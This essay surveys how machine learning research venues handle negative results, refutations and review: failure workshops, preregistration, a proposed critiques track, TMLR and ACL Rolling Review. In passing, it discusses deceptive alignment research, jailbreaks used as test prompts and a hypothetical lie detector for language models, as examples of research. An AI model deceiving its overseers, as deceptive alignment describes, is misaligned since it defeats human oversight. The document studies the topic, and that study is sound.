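Suppose 20 teams independently test an idea that doesn't work, each using the usual 5% significance level. Each team has a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance that at least one team gets one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If only positive results are published, readers will see any false positives but none of the negative results. The chance that two or more teams get false positives is 26%, and the second paper will then look like independent confirmation of the first.

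Machine learning papers often skip significance tests, but a team can still bias its results by trying many settings and reporting only the best one. When failures go unpublished, other groups waste work repeating them. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* notes that authors hold back negative results and journals reject them, but it is hard to say who is responsible because the authors may only be responding to what editors prefer. A new venue that accepts negative results removes the problem of journal rejection, but authors still have to think a failure is worth writing up.

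### Workshops for things that didn't work

Two series of workshops have collected failures since 2020. One of them, I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), first called for papers on new approaches that failed unexpectedly. The organisers preferred papers that explained the failure, but would accept one without an explanation if it showed why the result was interesting. They have changed the theme almost every year. The 2021 workshop at NeurIPS, *I (Still) Can't Believe It's Not Better*, was about "beautiful" ideas that should have worked, and the 2022 edition asked authors to state a hypothesis and then falsify it by experiment. For the 2025 meeting at ICLR, Blaas, DCosta and colleagues wrote in *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* that the series aims to "promote slow science".

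ICBINB's 2026 ICLR workshop, on the weaknesses of large language models, required four things in a four-page paper: a precisely stated problem, a solution from earlier literature, the disappointing outcome with numbers, and an investigation of why the solution failed. Authors could instead submit a two-page "tiny paper", which only had to describe a challenge and what went wrong. The topics included failures in safety training, and the workshop offered an "Entropic Award" for the most surprising negative result.

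The organisers of the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP blame natural language processing's focus on benchmark scores for discouraging research that tests hypotheses. They list many kinds of useful failure, including a trivial baseline that works suspiciously well, a component that contributes less than its inventors reported, and a proof that a method should not be expected to work. They also want failures that other people would otherwise repeat, such as a training trick that many practitioners would think reasonable to try. For 2026 they planned to have authors nominate the paper that reported the original positive result, so that both sides could discuss it at the meeting.

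Many of these papers are archival: they appear in permanent proceedings and count as formal publications. The language workshop publishes its four-page papers this way and also accepts short non-archival abstracts of work published elsewhere. ICBINB's 2025 papers appeared in a proceedings volume. When the organisers issued the 2026 call, they had not yet decided whether papers would be archival, but they promised a non-archival option for authors who wanted to submit a fuller version elsewhere later.

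Both series dropped the requirement for a positive result but gave authors little space. Four pages is enough to describe and diagnose one failed experiment, but not a three-year project that ended badly. Reports of such projects would probably save other researchers the most time.

### Reviewing the plan before the results

Preregistration addresses publication bias more directly, because reviewers accept or reject a study before anyone knows the result. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes how psychology journals use "registered reports" for this. Researchers submit their question, hypotheses and methods, reviewers judge those alone, and the journal publishes an accepted study whatever the result. In the example of the 20 teams, readers would see about 19 failures beside the one false success.

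After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, researchers tried preregistration at two NeurIPS workshops. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* described the first, in 2020, as a full pilot study. *Pre-registration in a nutshell* gives the timetable for 2021. Authors submitted a proposal of up to five pages, without experimental results, by 19 September. Reviewers had a week, authors could reply, and decisions went out on 22 October. Authors presented the proposals at the workshop in December and had until early May 2022 to submit the full paper. The second review checked only whether they had made a good-faith attempt to run the promised experiments.

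Preregistration gave reviewers the unfamiliar job of assessing the theoretical argument and the experimental design instead of comparing numbers, as Albanie, Henriques and colleagues explained in *The pre-registration workshop*. This suits careful work, but it requires reviewers who can tell a good design from a poor one. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* proposed a similar scheme in 2019 but doubted that it could cover all of machine learning, mostly because good reviewers are scarce.

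The pilot produced 23 papers, which the organisers published in an archival volume, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. Judging by their titles, most covered ordinary technical subjects such as video generation and hand-pose estimation, and none was about alignment. In the second round the organisers accepted ten proposals, but dblp's *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021) lists only three finished papers. The workshop does not seem to have run again.

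It is unclear why seven of the ten proposals never became papers in the volume. The proposals were non-archival, so teams with good results could take them to a bigger conference, and teams with bad results may have lost interest. If so, publication bias returned at the second stage. Software engineering conferences have sustained the model by giving authors more reason to finish. ICSME 2026, a software maintenance conference, runs its registered reports with an established journal, although the organisers were still finalising that agreement when they published the *Call for Registrations*.

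| Workshop series | Archival papers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ICBINB | A volume for the 2025 ICLR edition, among others | Running; next meeting on 11 December, at NeurIPS |
| Insights from Negative Results in NLP | Between 110 and 120 from 2020 to 2025 | Running; seventh edition scheduled for late October 2026 |
| NeurIPS preregistration workshops | 23 from 2020, 3 from 2021 | Apparently ended |

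Preregistration would suit some safety experiments well. When a company tests whether its own safety technique works, everyone involved has a reason to want it to work, and a plan reviewed in advance makes it harder to leave out an unwelcome result. Preregistration offers little to conceptual work, which has no experimental results to leave out.

### The proposed refutations track

Conferences deal badly with faults in published papers, which are a different matter from a researcher's own failed experiments. *Position*, the June 2025 proposal by Rylan Schaeffer and 13 co-authors for a "Refutations and Critiques" track, points out that the largest conferences have no editorial board that can withdraw a flawed paper and no way to attach a correction. One of its examples is an ICML 2022 Outstanding Paper, which claimed that training on a condensed dataset protects people's privacy. Carlini and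 colleagues argued in a preprint that the method did no better than a naive baseline and that one assumption in its proof was stronger than the conclusion, but the original paper still had its award.

Critics can already submit to the main track, and some have won prizes there. Schaeffer's group thinks getting a critique accepted there is harder than it should be, because reviewers who don't care about the original paper won't care about its faults either. Andreas Kirsch sent a critical reproduction to TMLR because the journal explicitly invites such studies, but he still had to push back forcefully against reviewers' indifference. Reviewers with ties to the criticised work can be a bigger obstacle than indifferent ones.

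The proposed track would run inside conferences such as NeurIPS, on their normal timetable, probably starting with a pilot. Authors could criticise their own earlier papers as well as other people's. The criticised researchers would take part in the review, and the conference would link an accepted critique to the original paper, much as a journal links a correction. Review might not be double-blind, since the evidence can include public exchanges between the two sides. The proposal is modelled on the datasets and benchmarks track, which NeurIPS created in 2021 because its ordinary criteria suited that work poorly.

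The proposal gives reviewers four principles. A critique must be rigorous, with evidence that reviewers can check, and substantive, so complaints about attribution or minor details aren't enough. It must also be constructive and address the research, not the researchers. Reviewers should judge a critique's significance by how influential the original work was and how much the critique changes the field's understanding.

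These principles would cover more than failed reproductions. Several papers had predicted that future models would degrade badly as they trained on text written by earlier models. Their experiments may well reproduce, but later work objected to their assumption that each model trains only on its predecessor's output, with the human-written data discarded. When researchers kept the older data, they found little or no degradation. Much of the disagreement in AI safety is also about assumptions. But the proposal is mainly about papers published at machine learning conferences, so it might not cover an influential safety argument that appeared only as a preprint or blog post.

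Schaeffer's group admits that a refutations track could attract petty or hostile submissions, and that coordinated campaigns might target researchers with famous papers. Refutations can also be wrong. One group announced that a defence against adversarial attacks was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. The proposed safeguards are strict review, several rounds of discussion and a right of reply.

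A track that publishes successful refutations but not failed attempts would have its own publication bias, a risk that gets less attention in the proposal. If 20 critics attack a sound paper and each has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a serious fault, the chance that at least one of them will have a false refutation to submit is again 64%. The track would need to publish some critiques that conclude the original was right, but the fourth principle gives reviewers little reason to accept them.

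### The min-p example

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) was written to show what a submission might look like. It re-examines a paper on the min-p sampler that ICLR chose for a talk in 2025 and that was the conference's 18th highest-scoring submission. Kirsch, whose trouble with reviewers the proposal describes, co-wrote the min-p paper. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a sampler decides which words the model may pick. Min-p discards any word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's. Its inventors claimed that this made text both better and more varied than the usual samplers did.

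Part of their evidence was a study in which people rated the text. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper had left out a third of the ratings, those for a second rival sampler. They then compared min-p with both rivals on quality and diversity at three levels of randomness, for a total of 12 tests. Min-p won five at the 5% level. However, with 12 independent tests, luck alone would produce at least one win about 46% of the time. Only one win remained significant after the standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The original paper had instead pooled all the settings, including one in which the main rival was badly configured, into a single test.

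The critics also reran a mathematics benchmark on a range of models and found that min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other samplers when all had the same amount of tuning. The rerun took about 6,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, more than any conference reviewer could manage in four weeks.

In response, the min-p team added the missing ratings to a table, ran a new study with human raters, and withdrew a claim about how many software projects used their method. Schaeffer and colleagues think the new study also shows no advantage, and that the min-p paper's conclusions still don't reflect the corrected data.

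### What conferences have done since

As of December 2026, no major machine learning conference appears to have created a refutations track. NeurIPS published the proposal for one, *Position*, in its 2025 position-paper track. The min-p critique appeared in the NeurIPS reproducibility track. That track provides some of what Schaeffer's group wanted, although its call includes no commitment to link a critique to its target.

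NeurIPS also added a contribution type for negative results to its main track. When it announced the type in April, NeurIPS (2026) warned that the bar would be high, and the two papers it gave as examples are both famous. One proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The other showed that the standard explanations for why models do well on new data could not account for neural networks. Neither is mainly a correction of one particular paper.

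### Which failures are worth publishing

NeurIPS has reason to set a high bar, since readers learn almost nothing from many failed experiments. Suppose a researcher gives an idea a 50% chance of working. A good experiment would detect a working idea 90% of the time and wrongly indicate success for a useless one 5% of the time. If the experiment fails, the chance that the idea works falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95), or about 10%. If a bug or poor tuning means the experiment would detect a working idea only 30% of the time, the chance after a failure is still 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95), or about 42%. Both papers would report that the method did not beat the baseline, although only the first failure is strong evidence against the idea.

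Reviewers have trouble telling whether a method failed because of a flaw in the method or because of poor code or tuning. Success is some evidence that the code and tuning were adequate, but after a failure the reviewer has to rule out every other cause from the text alone. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines address this by requiring deeper analysis, through careful experiments or proofs, and excluding papers that only report a disappointing experiment. The question must also be important and the result must contradict a popular belief, but the paper doesn't have to offer a fix.

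Requiring analysis is sensible, but requiring surprise is harder to reconcile with the purpose of publishing failures. Of the 20 teams in the earlier example, the 19 or so that fail have nothing surprising to report, because nobody yet believes that the idea works. Their results become surprising only after the lucky team has published and convinced people. So the rule can help correct a false belief that has already spread, but it does little to stop one from forming. ICBINB's two-page papers come closer to preventing false beliefs, and so does preregistration, where reviewers can ask before the experiment starts whether a failure would be informative.

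### Sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's March 2025 post on sparse autoencoders shows how hard that judgement can be even for specialists. Interpretability researchers had worked extensively on these small networks, which re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "latents" from a very large set. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept that a person can understand. Because there is no list of a model's true concepts to check the latents against, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

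The team compared this detector with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's raw internal activity. They trained both on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources, including new jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safety training) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as putting a dangerous-sounding text into capitals. A detector that relied on a few clear concepts should have worked better on unfamiliar prompts than one that could learn any stray pattern in the training data.

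The linear probe did better instead, ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9% of the time on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using the best single latent could not fit its training data, and one using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help the team notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, which made the two classes easier to tell apart, and the team removed this difference. Removing it probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates how useful the autoencoders are.

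The evidence doesn't suggest that conferences shut this result out. Smith and colleagues write that they did not think the material was a good fit for a paper. The post combined a collection of loose findings with a decision to give such research a lower priority, and the team had published a similar collection before. ICML's main track accepted a closely related negative result that year, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It also found that strong baselines matched or beat sparse autoencoders, and two of the DeepMind researchers co-wrote it. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the ICML team writes that they were repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared once they found a good enough baseline.

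Because the post was published on a forum, specialists also argued over it in public. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten the linear probe at this task. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that its failure was evidence against interpretability in general more than against autoencoders. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the team had changed direction because of several failed applications and known defects in autoencoders, and that this experiment was only one factor. Marks then agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts probably had a lot to reconsider.

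Smith and colleagues had raised much of this themselves. They suggested, among other possible causes, that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts and that their autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly. They guessed that several causes contributed. The finding would probably have met the 2026 NeurIPS guidelines on importance and surprise, since so many researchers had put work into the tool. It would have been less likely to meet them on deeper analysis, because a reviewer could fairly have asked the team to work out which cause was responsible. The team had just decided to work on other things, so it would have had little reason to spend months finding out.

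## Transactions on Machine Learning Research since 2022

When reviewers at Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) ask for more evidence, authors can respond by claiming less. Google DeepMind's team could therefore have published its sparse autoencoder result there without working out which of the suspected causes was responsible. It could have reported only that its detectors did worse than a linear probe on these prompts.

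TMLR is a free online journal that began taking papers in March 2022 as a companion to the older Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR). In *TMLR is now accepting submissions*, founding editors Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle (2022) hoped it would become "a continuous thoroughfare of publications and new ideas". It reviews conference-length papers anonymously, as a conference does, but has no yearly deadline or fixed number of places. It takes submissions all year except for about five weeks over the winter holidays.

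### What a paper has to show

TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* consist of two questions. The one TMLR considers more important is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims. The other is whether some of TMLR's readers would want to know the findings. TMLR decided in August 2026 to put more weight on clear writing, so the second question now also covers whether the paper explains its findings clearly.

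TMLR's interest criterion is meant to be easy to meet. A paper meets it if some researchers in its area could learn something from the paper, and a reviewer who is unsure should assume that they could. Reviewers must not reject a paper because its method isn't new or doesn't set a benchmark record. The journal deliberately left the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel" out of its criteria. A class report that reruns someone else's experiments without drawing a general lesson is an example of a paper that could fail.

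TMLR doesn't require new ideas, but its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* tell editors not to accept papers that wrongly claim to be new. Reviewers can check a claim of novelty as they would any other factual claim.

To illustrate the evidence question, suppose a team tells a language model to make some false statements about geography, then trains a simple classifier to spot them from the model's internal activity. The classifier correctly labels 47 of 50 test statements, and an older method correctly labels 45. The team presents the classifier as a lie detector for language models and writes in the abstract that it outperforms previous work.

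The reviewers object that the team tested its detector on one model and one subject, using lies it had asked the model to tell, and that the detector beat the older method by only two statements. The authors could test more models, several hundred more statements, and lies that a model tells without instructions, but that might take months, and the detector might turn out not to work. Or they could narrow the claim, with a new title and abstract reporting that, in one model, a classifier identified requested falsehoods about geography with 94% accuracy, about as well as an existing method. They could make that change in an afternoon, and either version could pass review.

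The reduced version would probably score lower at a conference, because reviewers there also grade significance. Under TMLR's policies, editors should accept a paper that meets the criteria "even if the contribution or significance of the work is modest". But if authors reduce a paper to one number about one model, a reviewer may fairly doubt that anyone would learn from it.

### From submission to decision

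Authors submit an anonymous paper on OpenReview and suggest an action editor, the researcher who runs the review and makes the decision. The table lists TMLR's time limits for each step.

| Step | Up to 12 pages | Over 12 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Editors-in-chief assign an action editor | 1 week | 1 week |
| Action editor checks the paper and assigns reviewers | 1 week | 1 week |
| Reviewers write their reviews | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
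| Authors and reviewers discuss the paper, and reviewers make recommendations | 2 to 4 weeks | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Action editor decides | 1 week | 1 week |
| Total | 7 to 9 weeks | 9 to 11 weeks |

TMLR accepts papers of any length that the content justifies, but warns that unusually long ones are likely to take longer. The page count excludes references and appendices. TMLR aims to reach a decision in about nine weeks but does not guarantee it, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

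The action editor can desk-reject a paper that is out of scope, of poor quality, or outside the expertise TMLR has available for review. An unusual conceptual paper could easily fall into the last group. But an action editor can invite an outsider to review a single paper, and anyone can volunteer to review through OpenReview. However, TMLR tells action editors to turn down volunteers whose profile is backed only by an unrecognisable personal email address, which could rule out some independent safety researchers.

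At least three reviewers assess each paper without seeing each other's reviews. They answer yes or no to each acceptance question, explain why, and list the changes they want, marking those they consider essential. TMLR doesn't ask them for scores at this stage. Once all the reviews are in, the public can read them, and the authors can reply and upload revised versions as often as they need. Each reviewer then recommends acceptance or rejection, firmly or tentatively. The action editor accepts the paper, accepts it with minor revisions, or rejects it. Authors can resubmit a rejected paper if they link to the old version and describe what they changed.

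The contested paper that scored 9, 9 and 2 would fare better under this procedure than under a conference's, because there is no average score for the 2 to lower. The reviewer who hates its premise has to identify a claim that lacks support, and the action editor has to decide whether the objection is sound. The drawback is that much depends on one editor's judgement.

Reviewers also have more time to read. TMLR assigns them one paper at a time and, by default, at most six a year, about as many as ICML's 2026 reviewers could expect in four weeks. Since July 2026, TMLR has also added one AI-written review to every submission as an experiment. That review assesses only whether the paper is sound, not whether it is interesting.

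### How much TMLR publishes and accepts

*2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, December 2024) records that TMLR published 908 papers in 2024, up from 550 in 2023. ML Anthology's *TMLR 2025*, a third-party index, lists 1,432 for 2025. That is a lot for a journal in its fourth year, and a little over a fifth as many as ICML accepted in 2026.

The founders had planned for 150 submissions a month, and said they would close the journal temporarily rather than let reviews slow down or assign anyone more papers. Submissions reached about that level in 2024. Midway through the year, the editors realised they were running short of action editors and recruited more, roughly doubling their number to 418.

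Reviewers were harder to find. TMLR had 2,026 of them, slightly fewer than in 2023. At six papers each, they could in theory have written about 12,000 reviews a year, more than twice the roughly 5,400 needed for 150 submissions a month. Yet action editors often complained that they couldn't find responsive reviewers, so a large pool evidently doesn't solve the reviewer shortage that conferences face.

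TMLR accepted 69% of the papers that reached a decision in 2024, or 51% including withdrawn and desk-rejected papers. Both figures were similar in 2023. ICLR (2026) accepted 39% of the papers that reached a decision (5,355 accepted and 8,408 rejected). Its official acceptance rate of 27.4% presumably includes withdrawals and desk rejections. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports a 24.5% acceptance rate for the main track.

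TMLR's acceptance rate is nearly double ICLR's on either measure, but a given paper wouldn't necessarily have twice the chance of acceptance at TMLR, because authors choose where to submit. Many probably try a conference first with their most exciting results and send TMLR the ones they expect conference reviewers to find dull.

Researchers can also now get credit for TMLR papers more easily. Some universities give credit only for journals in particular databases, and several authors had asked the editors to apply for inclusion. Scopus, one of the main databases, approved TMLR in January 2025. Selected papers can also be presented at major conferences.

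### How long authors wait

In 2024 the median time to a decision at TMLR was 97 days for papers of up to 12 pages, six days longer than in 2023. Longer papers took 113 days, only about two weeks more. Cho and colleagues compare the 97 days with 126 at NeurIPS that year, and estimate that TMLR could reach 60 to 70 days if editors and reviewers met every time limit.

ICML took only 92 days to return decisions in 2026, so TMLR isn't always faster once review has started. TMLR's advantage is that researchers can submit a paper as soon as it is ready. If the three big conferences spaced their deadlines evenly through the year, the average wait from finishing a paper to the next deadline would be two months.

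Zachary Robertson of Stanford University used public timestamps to measure the time from third review to decision for 4,865 TMLR papers in *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* (Robertson, 2026). Editors are supposed to decide within five weeks of the third review, unless the authors and reviewers are still discussing the paper. The median time was 45.2 days, 82.5% of papers took more than five weeks, and one in ten took more than 72 days. The delay has barely changed since 2023, though decisions were a few days faster in 2022. The true median is probably a little higher, because another 571 papers had their reviews but no decision yet.

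Robertson's post, written in February 2026, says the data were collected in February 2025. The correct date is almost certainly February 2026, because his sample, with about 28% rejected, contains some 3,500 accepted papers, and TMLR had published only about 1,735 by December 2024. The post also gives the total number of submissions as both 5,844 and 5,784, but the difference is too small to matter much for the results.

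Most of the delay may come before the third review, and Robertson measured only the time after it. The median total time is 97 days and the median time after the third review is 45, which would leave about 52 days before that review, where TMLR's limits allow 28. This estimate is rough because the two medians cover different sets of papers, but it is consistent with the editors' complaints about unresponsive reviewers.

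Papers with slow decisions don't seem more likely to be rejected. Editors rejected 26.9% of the papers they decided within 15 to 35 days and 30.5% of those that took 75 to 100 days, a difference that could easily be chance. TMLR lets authors keep revising during the discussion, so Robertson's data can't show that the extra wait is purely administrative, as he concludes. Some papers that would have been rejected in week five may have been accepted in week ten because the authors ran a missing experiment or toned down the abstract.

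### Slow projects and failed ones

TMLR has no submission deadline or page limit, so researchers can submit when they have an answer, at whatever length it needs. This removes two of the obstacles to long-horizon work, but researchers still have nothing to put on a CV until they have that answer.

A team that publishes each stage of a project as a conference paper can't later publish the whole account in TMLR, which doesn't accept expanded conference papers and forbids authors to reuse text, figures or results from any archival publication. JMLR does accept expanded conference papers, but in 2021 its median time to a first decision was over 200 days. The team could instead release interim results as preprints or non-archival workshop papers, which are exempt from TMLR's rule, but it would get less credit for them.

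The journal suits negative results better than any conference does. It welcomes papers that show the strengths and weaknesses of existing techniques and, unlike NeurIPS's guidelines, its policies don't require results to be surprising. Of the 20 teams that tried the same useless idea, all 19 that failed could in principle publish, provided some readers would still learn from the later reports.

TMLR's requirement that evidence support a paper's claims also works well for weak experiments. After a failed experiment, a paper can report that the method didn't beat the baseline under stated settings without ruling out bugs and poor tuning, which it would have to do to claim that the idea doesn't work. Readers still learn what the experiment showed. TMLR can't do much, though, about researchers who don't think a failure is worth weeks of writing.

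### Arguments that no experiment settles

TMLR is much clearer about surveys than about position papers. It welcomes surveys that draw new connections between papers, highlight trends or suggest open problems, and gave 28 of them a special certification in 2024, twice as many as in 2023. Its policies also invite new analytical frameworks and formal definitions of new learning tasks, so conceptual work is clearly welcome if it is mathematical. The policies neither invite nor exclude position papers.

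A purely verbal argument about future systems is harder to publish in TMLR. Editors are supposed to reject "bold statements unsupported by empirical or rigorous evidence", but the policies don't define rigorous evidence. A proof must count, but the action editor decides whether a careful argument in plain English does.

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper on deceptive alignment, shows how the evidence question might apply to conceptual work. It defines new terms, which don't need evidence, though reviewers can ask whether the definitions are clear and useful. Reviewers can check its reasoning about how deceptive alignment could arise step by step, as they would an informal proof. If the paper had also claimed that training will probably produce deceptively aligned models, a sceptical reviewer could reasonably have answered no to the evidence question, because nobody in 2019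 could have tested that claim.

The authors could then have replaced "probably will" with "could", and the paper would have passed. Narrowing the claim also made the lie-detector paper acceptable, and that paper still contains a finding. An argument about risk loses more from this change, because the likelihood is often what readers most need to know. A researcher deciding whether to work on deceptive alignment for five years wants to know how probable it is, since a great many disasters are possible.

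A doubtful reviewer is also harder to satisfy when the dispute is about a premise, because there is no test the authors can run to settle it, as there can be for an experimental paper. They can only keep answering objections. TMLR at least allows this, since it does not limit the number of exchanges during the discussion, whereas ICML gave authors only two replies. Authors can also suggest an action editor who knows the subject, if the journal has one.

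TMLR has accepted some papers that mainly make an argument. The 2025 list includes *AI Agents That Matter*, a critique of how researchers evaluate AI agents, and *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, which, judging by its title, argues for mathematical models of that relationship. The first comes with code, and the second is about mathematics, so neither shows that TMLR would accept an argument with no experiments or formal content. The Alignment Journal, which safety researchers launched in 2026, explicitly accepts conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong". TMLR could give its reviewers similar advice without changing its two review questions.

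### Does a low bar let in unimportant papers?

An obvious complaint about TMLR is that a journal that publishes anything correct will fill up with papers hardly anyone needs. The Alignment Journal shares this concern about its own field, and aims to publish papers that are the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. It directs work that might be useful one day to arXiv or to journals that check only correctness.

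TMLR's editors reply that reviewers should judge importance separately, after correctness. Accepted papers judged important can earn certifications, as reproducibility reports can. A Featured Certification is meant to be roughly equivalent to a talk at a top conference, and an Outstanding Certification to a best paper award. Reviewers can speculate about a paper's impact when they recommend these labels, and a wrong guess doesn't keep a sound paper out. The editors also argue that emphasising correctness makes room for topics that mainstream venues don't accept yet but that may become important.

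Decent evidence supports the editors' side. Cortes and Lawrence found no correlation between review scores and later citations among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014. If reviewers can't tell which good papers will matter, a journal loses little by not asking them to.

However, readers and hiring committees still need a way to choose among 1,432 papers a year. They will look at the certifications, and the same kinds of reviewers and editors award those. An Outstanding Certification has gone to *A Generalist Agent*, and the 2025 award went to *Mantis*, a paper on training models to handle several images at once. Both are about making AI more capable. An odd conceptual paper may get into TMLR more easily than into ICML, but without a certification it may not impress either group.

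AI has made the complaint more serious, since researchers can now produce a plausible paper with very little work. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, picked ten submissions that were heading for desk rejection and asked to talk to their authors first. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that one author withdrew, one was too busy to talk and one didn't turn up. Shah discussed the other seven papers with their authors, who ranged from undergraduates to university teachers. In three of these conversations, the authors couldn't answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or what its symbols meant. TMLR rejected all ten submissions. Shah had chosen papers that already looked bad, so this doesn't show how common the problem is among all submissions.

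The editors announced a larger change on 1 December 2026. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) argues that AI lets people do much more with the same effort, while journals still judge papers by thresholds set years ago. From January 2027, TMLR will expect projects to be "much more ambitious" than they were a year or two earlier. Some authors will have to pass an automated interview about their paper before it goes to review. Every author will also have to explain how their paper fits into a broader research agenda.

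The last requirement could help people on long projects, who may have few papers but do have an agenda to describe. The call for ambition is more worrying for the other researchers TMLR was meant to help. It is hard to reconcile with accepting modest contributions, and it brings back a judgement of significance that TMLR had deliberately left out of its acceptance criteria. TMLR also encourages authors to supply interactive visualisations and working systems that the public can use, and will relax anonymity to make this easier. Researchers whose method failed, or who have written a conceptual argument, usually have no working system to show.

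## Rolling review joined to conferences, and limits on submissions, 2021 to 2026

TMLR reviews papers all year but has no annual meeting where authors can present them. Researchers in natural language processing have kept their conferences but separated review from them, and the big machine learning conferences have begun inviting journal authors to present their work. These arrangements make authors less dependent on a single yearly deadline but don't produce more reviewers. By 2026 several conferences were limiting how many papers a person could submit.

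### Reviews first, conference second

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on natural language processing, launched ACL Rolling Review (ARR) in 2021. Authors send a paper to ARR instead of to a conference, reviewers assess it, and an area chair writes a summary with a recommendation. The authors can then "commit" the paper and its reviews to a conference such as EMNLP or NAACL, whose chairs use those reviews to decide whether to accept it. Authors who want better reviews can revise the paper and resubmit it in a later cycle, usually to the same reviewers.

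An author who resubmits a rejected ICML paper to another conference starts again with new reviewers. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) should suit a contested argument better, since authors can answer an objection over several months and the same reviewers can judge whether the answer works. However, a reviewer who rejected the paper's premise may also return.

ARR began with monthly deadlines and later spaced its cycles further apart. Its 2026 cycles included January, May and October. Authors therefore have to wait for a shared deadline again, though not for a whole year, and a popular conference can overload the cycle that precedes it. The May 2026 cycle, which supplied papers to EMNLP, drew about 17,000 submissions.

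Most of what the organisers have learned concerns reviewers. They used to rely on volunteers, and ACL Rolling Review (ARR)'s *Changes to reviewing workload requirement starting from February cycle* asked for at least 12 reviews from a volunteer nominated on three papers and 16 from one nominated on four or more. In May 2025 they began requiring qualified authors to review. ARR's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025) let them assign reviews to any author with two papers at main ACL events or in the companion series Findings, plus a third in the ACL's archive or at a major AI venue. By the end of the year they had added penalties. ARR's *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) warned that ARR would desk-reject papers whose authors had not registered to review, and would stop unresponsive reviewers from seeing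 the reviews of their own papers.

*ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), from ACL Rolling Review (ARR), reports that 38% of the May 2026 submissions came from authors with no available publication record, and that some were spam. Since October 2026, ARR has reviewed only as many papers as its reviewers can handle. Each paper needs a qualified supporter who will review or chair for that cycle and who vouches that the paper is ready for a top conference. One person can support at most two papers, which can require them to write up to ten reviews. Papers without a supporter enter a lottery for the remaining capacity, and ARR can desk-reject those not selected.

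The odds in that lottery depend heavily on how many reviews the supporters write. In a cycle like May's, about 10,500 papers would have a supporter and 6,500 would not. If each paper needs four reviews and supporters write the maximum of five per supported paper, each supported paper leaves one spare review. Together, the spare reviews would cover about 2,600 of the unsupported papers, or 40%. If supporters average four and a half reviews per supported paper, the share falls to 20%.

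ACL Rolling Review says it won't guarantee newcomers one paper each because most authors with unsupported papers were submitting only one. The exemption would have readmitted most of the excess papers. ICLR had already given new authors nearly the same exemption for its 2027 meeting.

### Conference places for journal papers

The ACL also has a journal, *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, whose authors can present at ACL conferences. The big three machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, borrowed the idea. Their *Announcement of new NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track* offered authors from JMLR, TMLR's older companion, a presentation at their choice of NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 or ICML 2023.

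In October 2023, ICLR invited researchers whose TMLR papers had a Featured or Outstanding Certification to present them at its 2024 meeting. For 2025, it planned to invite presentations of about 100 TMLR papers from the previous two years, hoping to show good TMLR work to a broader audience. Papers without those certifications could now qualify if TMLR's reviewers and action editors recommended them. According to Cho and colleagues, the final selection was 75 papers, about one in twenty of the nearly 1,460 that TMLR had published in 2023 and 2024.

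On 21 October 2025, TMLR joined the three conferences' joint track and introduced a Journal to Conference Certification. A TMLR paper can enter the track at ICLR or the other two conferences only if it has a suitable certification, is recent, and is not an extension of an earlier conference paper.

By 2026, most papers in the NeurIPS journal track came from TMLR. NeurIPS (2025) had 34 journal papers, 14 from JMLR and 20 from the *Annals of Statistics*. NeurIPS (2026) has 88, of which 64 are from TMLR, 16 from JMLR and 8 from the *Annals*. Judging by their titles, the TMLR papers are mostly conventional technical work on topics such as image captioning and data compression, and none is a conceptual argument about AI risk. A few are close to safety research, including a detector for malicious prompts and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose.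 The index appeared as a preprint in October 2023, three years before its NeurIPS presentation.

These arrangements mostly confirm that prestige comes from conferences. NeurIPS respects TMLR enough to accept its judgement that a paper is sound, but the reward for an especially good journal paper is a place at a conference. Selection for the conference also depends on how interesting a paper is, which TMLR tries to keep out of its acceptance decisions, so a modest negative result can get into the journal and still have little chance of a poster.

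Conferences also differ in how they treat the journals. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, lists JMLR and four statistics journals for its 2026 journal track, but not TMLR. At ICLR, a TMLR paper qualifies its author to review for the 2027 meeting, as a NeurIPS paper does.

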